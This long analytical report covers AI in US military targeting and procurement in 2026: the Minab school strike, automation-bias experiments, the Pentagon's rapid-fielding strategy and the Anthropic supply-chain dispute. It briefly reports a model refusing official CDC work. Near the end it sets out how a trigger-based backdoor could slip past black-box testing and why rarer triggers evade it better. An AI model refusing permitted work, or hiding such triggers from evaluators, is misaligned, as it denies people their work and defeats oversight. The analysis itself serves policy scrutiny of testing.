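On the first day of the war a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. US officials told The New York Times that an American missile was responsible.

The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps still showed it as part of the base. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Evidence of the change was easy to find. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes satellite images with new walls and a separate entrance,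 and the school had its own website. But reviewers had little reason to doubt the old record if they did not compare old and new images.

Officials first blamed people, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry, which remains unpublished. *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI as causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It is unclear whether Claude had any part in this.

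These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence that it did not create. A human planner with the same record could have chosen the same building, but would have had to spend some time on it and might have looked at a recent photograph.

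Minab also shows that a system can pass the obvious test, a comparison of its target list with the military's own records, when those records are wrong. The school would have counted as a correct target, just as a shared mistake about a phone would pass as correct in the check on Lavender. Testers would have caught the error only by comparing a sample of entries with evidence from outside the database, such as new images or, in this case, the school's website.

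### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. A person can follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite fault, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but people are less likely to catch them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review that found people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. B. described a similar change in Gaza, where officers checked more carefully at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

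Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use such advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

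People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to defer to it. But these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance more than error.

The 2026 study gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. It looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the danger because they appear to include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers' statistical model predicts that when the advice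 is wrong, cadets follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably far too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which would give about 524 trials with advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and to have counted keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

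The cadets' lower error rate is still encouraging. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested, as sensible users should. Military training may be the reason, though the study can't separate its effect from other differences between the groups. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

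Conditions in a real headquarters are worse than in the experiments in at least two ways. Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, while an officer using Maven or Lavender starts from the machine's answer. In the easier rounds, participants could also see that the advice was wrong, but the reviewers at Minab apparently could not, because their records contained the same mistake. Better training would help an officer who ignores contrary evidence, but it wouldn't help one who has no such evidence.

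### Whether these systems spare civilians

People make terrible targeting decisions without AI, and sometimes against a computer's advice. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. B. defended Lavender to +972 Magazine on similar grounds, saying he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier whose friend had just been killed.

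This is a serious argument, but consistency helps only if the program applies a good rule. With a badly chosen definition of "Hamas operative", the army misjudges everyone who fits it, whereas an angry soldier may misjudge one person. The army can find and correct a bad definition more easily than it can correct the judgment of thousands of soldiers, but the officers' account suggests that in Gaza it was more inclined to widen the definition when it needed targets.

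Faster targeting could also save civilians if commanders used the time saved to check targets. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Reversing those proportions would let them examine each target far more closely. But in both campaigns, commanders seem to have used much of the time saved to attack more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

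After the Minab school strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This may be the best use yet proposed for these systems. Comparing every site on a target list with recent images is dull work that people skip when they are busy, and a program could have flagged the school's new walls. The checking program would help most if it used different data from the program that made the list.

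This evidence does not show whether AI has reduced civilian deaths. AI's effect cannot be isolated from the death toll in Gaza, because the army also changed its rules on how many civilians a strike could kill. The one notorious error in Iran, at Minab, is not enough to judge by either. One mistaken strike among 13,000 would be a remarkably good record, but we could know it was the only one only if someone had looked for others. The Pentagon could start by picking 300 of the strikes at random and investigating what each one hit. Even if none of the 300 were mistaken, by the rule for failure-free trials there could still have been up to 130 mistaken strikes in the campaign.

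## The Pentagon's order to field new AI models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, the month before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to turn the American military into an "AI-first" force. Under it, the Department of War (2026) is to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which gives testers at most that long to evaluate them.

### What the January strategy orders

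The strategy directs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs many of the Pentagon's AI projects, to agree on a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Read strictly, this means the Pentagon must be able to deploy a model that fast, but doesn't have to deploy every one. The strategy also makes this speed "a primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that can't keep up may lose the contract. The only other criterion with that rank is "model objectivity", not reliability in military tasks. The strategy links objectivity to truthful answers and the absence of ideological "tuning".

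Hegseth also told staff to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The closing phrase suggests that he counts testing among the obstructions, and the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* reads the sentence that way, though it could also mean that officials should remove whatever obstructs testing. In a speech on the strategy, Hegseth gave much the same list and added "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education.

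A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. This is a wide power, because the Pentagon itself wrote most of its rules on testing AI, including Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual on operational testing. But the board can't waive the defence act for 2026. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the act contains binding requirements on AI cybersecurity, assessment teams and "sandbox" environments, where staff can try out a system safely. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon's haste but think the removal of some other barriers was long overdue.

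Officials also had 180 days, until 8 July, to start writing the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who set up the board, told DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, that the Pentagon would obey the law but would not let suppliers set the rules for its use of their products. This principle was at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and it also affects testing. A supplier may forbid a use because it objects to it, or because it knows the model does the job badly. The new clause removes both kinds of restriction, so the government has to find out for itself which lawful tasks a model does badly.

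The strategy makes a general judgment about such dangers: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment". In Washington the word often means agreement between offices, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about how quickly the department learns and delivers. On that reading, it expresses impatience with bureaucracy. An AI researcher would take "imperfect alignment" to mean that a model's goals may differ from its users' goals. On that reading, Hegseth accepted this risk without any estimate of its size. The judgment applies to seven "pace-setting projects". It is easy to accept for the office chatbots among them, but much harder for the software for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

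### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. In it the White House sets out four "pillars":

- adoption, which means giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay";
- adaptation, which means using commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers where it suits the task;
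- assurance, which means making sure that AI systems are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and testing them;
- accountability, which means that commanders and heads of agencies answer for lawful use.

The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no supplier can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is mainly meant to stop a company from switching off or degrading a system that troops depend on, but it could also help testers know whether the model in use is still the one they tested.

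NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, that guidance prohibited some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has no such lists, but it gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, which could restore some of them.

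Commentators disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz find "more continuity than change." Horowitz is a former Pentagon official who also worked on the aircraft-recognition experiments. The article mostly discusses human responsibility for the use of AI, on which the two memorandums are similar. EPIC has the better case on checks before use, because agencies lost a set of minimum practices before anyone had written new ones.

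Two assurance tasks were due within 120 days, by 3 October. The Pentagon had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk with the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret networks. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing AI.

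Kane and Chaudhry accuse the White House of naming no office responsible for assurance, directing no money to it and requiring new models to be deployed within a month. The charge about deployment is wrong. The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's strategy, and NSPM-11 uses only vaguer phrases, such as "rapid onboarding". The charge about offices is half right. The memorandum names the officials who must write the testing methods, but not who must apply them to a particular model before staff use it, or who could stop a deployment if the results were bad. They are right that it directs no money to the work, but only Congress can appropriate money, which the White House acknowledges by making a planned AI test range "subject to the availability of appropriations".

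Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes a more favorable view, saying in the article with Horowitz that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". The dates suggest otherwise, because the Pentagon's staff were under orders from January to prepare for 30-day deployment, almost nine months before the standard testing methods were due.

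### Cuts to the testing office

Hegseth had already shrunk the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), issued on 27 May, left the office with 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff and removed its contractors within a week. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year by ending "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

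Counts of the earlier staff differ. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the GAO found 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times (2025) reported 82 civilians. The order cut civilian staffing by between 63% and 76%, depending on the count. Posts had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

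The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The office had about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the order and nearly six just after it. If the list stayed the same length, it still had nearly four per post in January.

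Staff told the GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and that the armed services were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" faults. Staff also had trouble accessing test data for about two months because a contractor managed it. The GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but judged that the office could oversee less. In a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees say that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes being fast-tracked to fielding, and that its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

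These cuts don't explain how the Pentagon tested its chatbots, since the office deals mainly with weapons. They matter more as language models move closer to combat, because the office wrote the 2024 manual that excludes generative AI, and someone has to extend it to cover those models. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the seven projects, in which AI programs scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for it, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. Much depends on whether the Pentagon keeps that promise, since Agent Network probably falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it is not a weapon and officers make the decisions.

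### How ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's chatbot platform

GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's staff use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a hasty launch. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and at least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers had sent it. Hegseth cleared up the confusion in a memo that told everyone to use AI "every single day".

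GenAI.mil grew quickly, reaching 1.1 million users after two months (Breaking Defense, 2026) and 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of three million (Military Times, 2026). In May, Michael told senators that it had 1.4 million users, up from 80,000 before the site existed (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). That comparison looks misleading. NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that GenAI.mil replaced, had 80,000 users after its first three months but 700,000 when it closed (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*). If Michael's 80,000 was NIPRGPT's early count, use had doubled from the chatbot's final total rather than grown seventeenfold.

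None of these figures shows how often the chatbots were right. In the Pentagon's best example of their value, the 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. The job usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The saving is large, and an exercise is a sensible place to try the tool, but the time and staff saved do not measure the quality of the plan.

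OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the site. The company expected this in early July, but staff got access only on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) attributes months of that time to security testing. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds a separate environment for each model. The NSA then looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

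The resulting clearance, Impact Level 5, means that the environment is fit to hold sensitive unclassified information, not that ChatGPT summarises it correctly. Searching for ways the model might escape is relevant to a model with bad goals, because a secure environment limits what it can do, but that security doesn't prevent harm from the text it writes for its users. The Pentagon may also have tested accuracy, though it does not appear to have published results for ChatGPT. In April one of its AI officials, Robert Malpass, praised a team working on how to evaluate "the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work that uses AI.

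The 203 days are nearly seven times the limit in Hegseth's strategy. The comparison is a little unfair because a new supplier has to start from nothing, and later versions should pass through the same environment faster. Still, testers could have spent months measuring ChatGPT's reliability on military paperwork during the security work without delaying the launch.

Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon say they do not want GenAI.mil's models used in combat, so most mistakes should do little harm. But the range of uses is growing. In March the site gained a tool for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and within five weeks staff had made more than 100,000 of them. Checking each one for an hour would take 50 people a year.

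### Eight suppliers on classified networks

The Pentagon has also opened its classified networks to more companies. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and it added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. The agreements cover networks for information up to the secret level and networks for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

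Kane and Chaudhry describe this as growth from one supplier to eight on the most highly classified networks. The original supplier, Anthropic, is not among the eight. The change may be less abrupt than it sounds. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the department had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military scenarios. And some of the eight, such as Oracle, are better known for computing services than for frontier models.

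More suppliers make the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael used that phrase for when defence leaders realised how much they relied on Anthropic. An analyst could also check models by giving two of them the same reports and looking closely wherever the summaries disagree, though this won't catch a mistake that both make. But every model needs its own tests. If four developers each release a new model every two months, testers would have 24 to test a year, or two every 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not enlarged its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

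### The July demonstrations

The strategy gave the seven projects six months, until 9 July, to have military users demonstrate their first results. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon missed this deadline and made no statements about the projects' status. The second claim is too strong, because Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reported the launch of one of the projects, Agent Network, two weeks before the deadline. The Potomac Officers Club also describes a January trial in Florida for Swarm Forge, a drone warfare project, in which troops sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. It mentions a second trial planned for June.

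Neither account gives results, such as how many of the tanks the drones hit or how often Agent Network's options were based on a mistake. Such figures would have been more useful than a launch announcement, because the strategy called for demonstrations involving the people who would use the systems.

### The argument for speed

Supporters of speed worry most about rivals. Michael told the senators that if the United States loses its technological lead, its troops "will pay the price in combat". Democrats share the concern. At the same hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin put China 6 to 12 months behind in AI. If China is six months behind but its forces field each new model immediately, American forces that wait seven months for every model, as they did for ChatGPT, would be a month behind China's.

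China's military discloses little about how it tests AI, so it's hard to tell how fast it is actually fielding AI systems. Biometric Update reports that China and Russia have announced deployments of battlefield algorithms and autonomous systems, but an announcement is weak evidence that a system works. If China tests less than the United States, its forces may get unreliable tools sooner. If it tests as much, the United States could keep pace without cutting its own tests. Slotkin's estimate is about who has the most capable AI, so it doesn't show how much China tests.

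Waiting also means using older models, which make mistakes that newer ones would avoid. Suppose the invented army headquarters produces 10,000 summaries a month, and 2% of them are misleading, but a new model would reduce that to 1%. Each month of delay then results in 100 extra misleading summaries. Six months of careful testing would result in 600, which might be more than the testing would prevent.

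This is the best argument for the 30-day rule, but it assumes that the new model is better at the army's task. Testers could check that within the 30 days. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 2,300 summaries from each model. At ten minutes a summary, five analysts could check all 4,600 in a month. Even showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, which requires 30,000 trials without a failure, would take about 30 analysts the same month. The Pentagon employs three million people, so it could assign that many analysts to its most important uses, though not to every use. The shortage of testers, which Hegseth's cuts made worse, is therefore a bigger obstacle to testing than the deadline.

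Supporters of speed also say that people learn by using a system. Chris Manning, who oversees the Army's research, told the senators that in a new Army programme "speed is more important than perfection" and that soldiers should try prototypes early. This is reasonable, because soldiers experience conditions at the front that testers can only guess at. But users learn only from mistakes they notice, such as a wrong date on a travel form. A commander reading a summary has no way to spot that it left out three reports. To learn from such omissions, the Pentagon would have to check a random sample of summaries against their sources. The strategy calls for measures of speed, usage and "mission impact", but does not mention error rates.

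The Pentagon is moving more slowly on at least one sensitive task. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI that decides what information to classify, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The order allows six months to begin a small deployment, and the system will handle the whole department's decisions only if the trial succeeds. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the system could reduce over-classification but might also misclassify information faster than people do. A small trial is a good way to test for both effects, if someone checks the system's decisions.

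### Whether operators will trust untested tools

Kane and Chaudhry reply that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will work around it. The Pentagon would then gain nothing from having fielded the newest model quickly.

To show how unreliable the models are, they cite HalluLens, a benchmark of how often models invent facts. On short factual questions, frontier models did so in roughly 27% to 85% of cases. The wide range is more useful to their case than the rates themselves, because it shows that a buyer can't assume one model is as reliable as another. The benchmark dates from April 2025 and the models it tested are now old, so a supporter of the 30-day rule could use the same figures to argue for replacing them sooner.

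GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users despite a lack of published reliability tests. They may come to distrust it after a visible failure, but Kane and Chaudhry also warn of the opposite danger, that fluent answers will make operators defer to it too much. Overreliance can also lead to distrust, when people rely on a tool until it makes an embarrassing mistake and then refuse to use it even where it works well.

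The West Point cadets relied more on advice from a source that researchers described as well tested, which offers some support for the argument about trust. But the cadets knew about the testing only from that description, so commanders could win the same trust by telling their staff that a model was well tested, whether or not anyone had tested it.

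## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, a risk to its supply chain. Officials argued that a company that disagreed with them about how its model should be used might sabotage the model. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had grounds for this fear, based on much the same evidence.

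### A contract with two limits

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of that evidence. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

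Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare roughly means letting the model use deadly force without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

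In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth later extended this condition to every AI contract in his January strategy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March.

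Amodei supported the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet conduct it reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. In support of the limit on surveillance, he argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Testers could check the claim about autonomous warfare with the methods the military already uses for weapons. But Judge Lin's order cites no failure rate from either side for Claude in such a role. The Pentagon does not seem to have disputed the claim much. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". His objection was that a supplier should not have a veto.

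### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

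Amodei refused in public on 26 February, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In her March ruling, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Judge Lin gave examples of how broad these measures were. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor.

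The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code, which grew out of congressional concern in 2010 about foreign components, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It defines supply-chain risk only as sabotage and similar interference by "an adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power, but its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by any person. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there over that designation. It sued in California over the Section 3252 designation and the public orders of 27 February.

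### Whether Anthropic could sabotage Claude

The Pentagon based its designation on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which the model gets worse as the company introduces new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael's evidence was more about the company's conduct than its technology. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had later questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software contractor, and that the company had aired the dispute in the press. In court, the government added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease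 Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

The phone call is the most serious of these, because an officer in a battle cannot wait for a company to answer. But Anthropic could not have stopped the model from working, so an officer who didn't call would only have breached a contract. Nothing came of the executive's question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The CDC incident does show that a model can refuse official work because of choices its developer made earlier, without anyone at the company interfering at the time.

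Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business. They said that the company hands over a finished model, which runs on systems Anthropic can't enter, and that Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not learn from use, so it can't drift. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

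The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later, he discussed only the danger from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Judge Lin that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was a "poisoned" new version.

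This later fear is much harder to dismiss. As Anthropic described the tests, evaluators give a new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and with set baselines. This is black-box testing. It should catch a model that is generally worse than the last one, but it could easily miss deliberate sabotage. Suppose a supplier trained a model to give wrong coordinates only when a prompt names a certain town, and one prompt in 50,000 does. The chance that 30,000 test prompts never mention the town is

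(1 − 1/50,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so the sabotage would get through more often than not. A careful saboteur would choose a rarer trigger and improve those odds.

The Pentagon could have made this argument to Judge Lin, citing the statement in its own guidebook that the testing of generative AI was in its infancy. She noted instead that it had introduced nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests were good enough. But the argument would have applied equally to every other supplier, including the eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for classified networks in May. Because the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

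A buyer that can't fully inspect a product can reasonably consider whether it trusts the seller. But an open dispute over contract terms is poor evidence of secret sabotage, because a company that planned to sabotage its model would do better to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered and avoid attention.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She found no "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and pointed out that many defence software suppliers could put something harmful in an update. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a chance to respond before the designation.

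The Pentagon's process for assessing the risk is as troubling as the result. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Hegseth also had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and explain this to Congress, but he only asserted it. An intelligence official outside the negotiations might have asked Anthropic's engineers whether they could shut Claude off, and learned within a day that they couldn't.

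Lin thought officials' later behaviour showed the fear was not genuine. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports she cited.

The government's own lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing a better contract would not have removed the danger, which undermines the possible defense that Michael hoped one would restore trust. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence of bad faith, because suddenly removing software that troops rely on in a war could be riskier than a small chance of sabotage.

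Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. It remained free to choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In April, all three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

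On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

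The government can meet this standard without showing that sabotage is likely, because even a very small chance of sabotage is a risk, and the harm could be severe if the system helps to choose targets. But nobody can rule out a small chance of sabotage by any developer of a large language model. Unless judges also ask what makes one supplier worse than the rest, the secretary could use the law against whichever company he liked least. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, had argued in August that courts should distinguish genuine national security judgments from pretexts before deferring to them.

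Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk". At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

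### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
| Whose sabotage it covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Risk of sabotage by Anthropic | No articulable basis | Ample support for finding a risk |
| Constitution | Retaliation for speech, and no fair process | No limit exceeded |
| Practical result | Strikes down this designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

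Each court reviewed a different order under a different law, and neither has authority over the other. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can keep using it for business unrelated to the military.

The courts' accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. According to the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals court's view was that the government acted because of Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech". The same memo by Michael was the main source of the Pentagon's reasons in both cases.

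A technical investigation could have given the judges better evidence than the memo did. In March Michael said the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. By August the government had not claimed to have found any. The lack of a reported finding is stronger evidence about whether Claude has a backdoor than an inference from the company's remarks to the press, but it isn't proof, since audits can miss backdoors.

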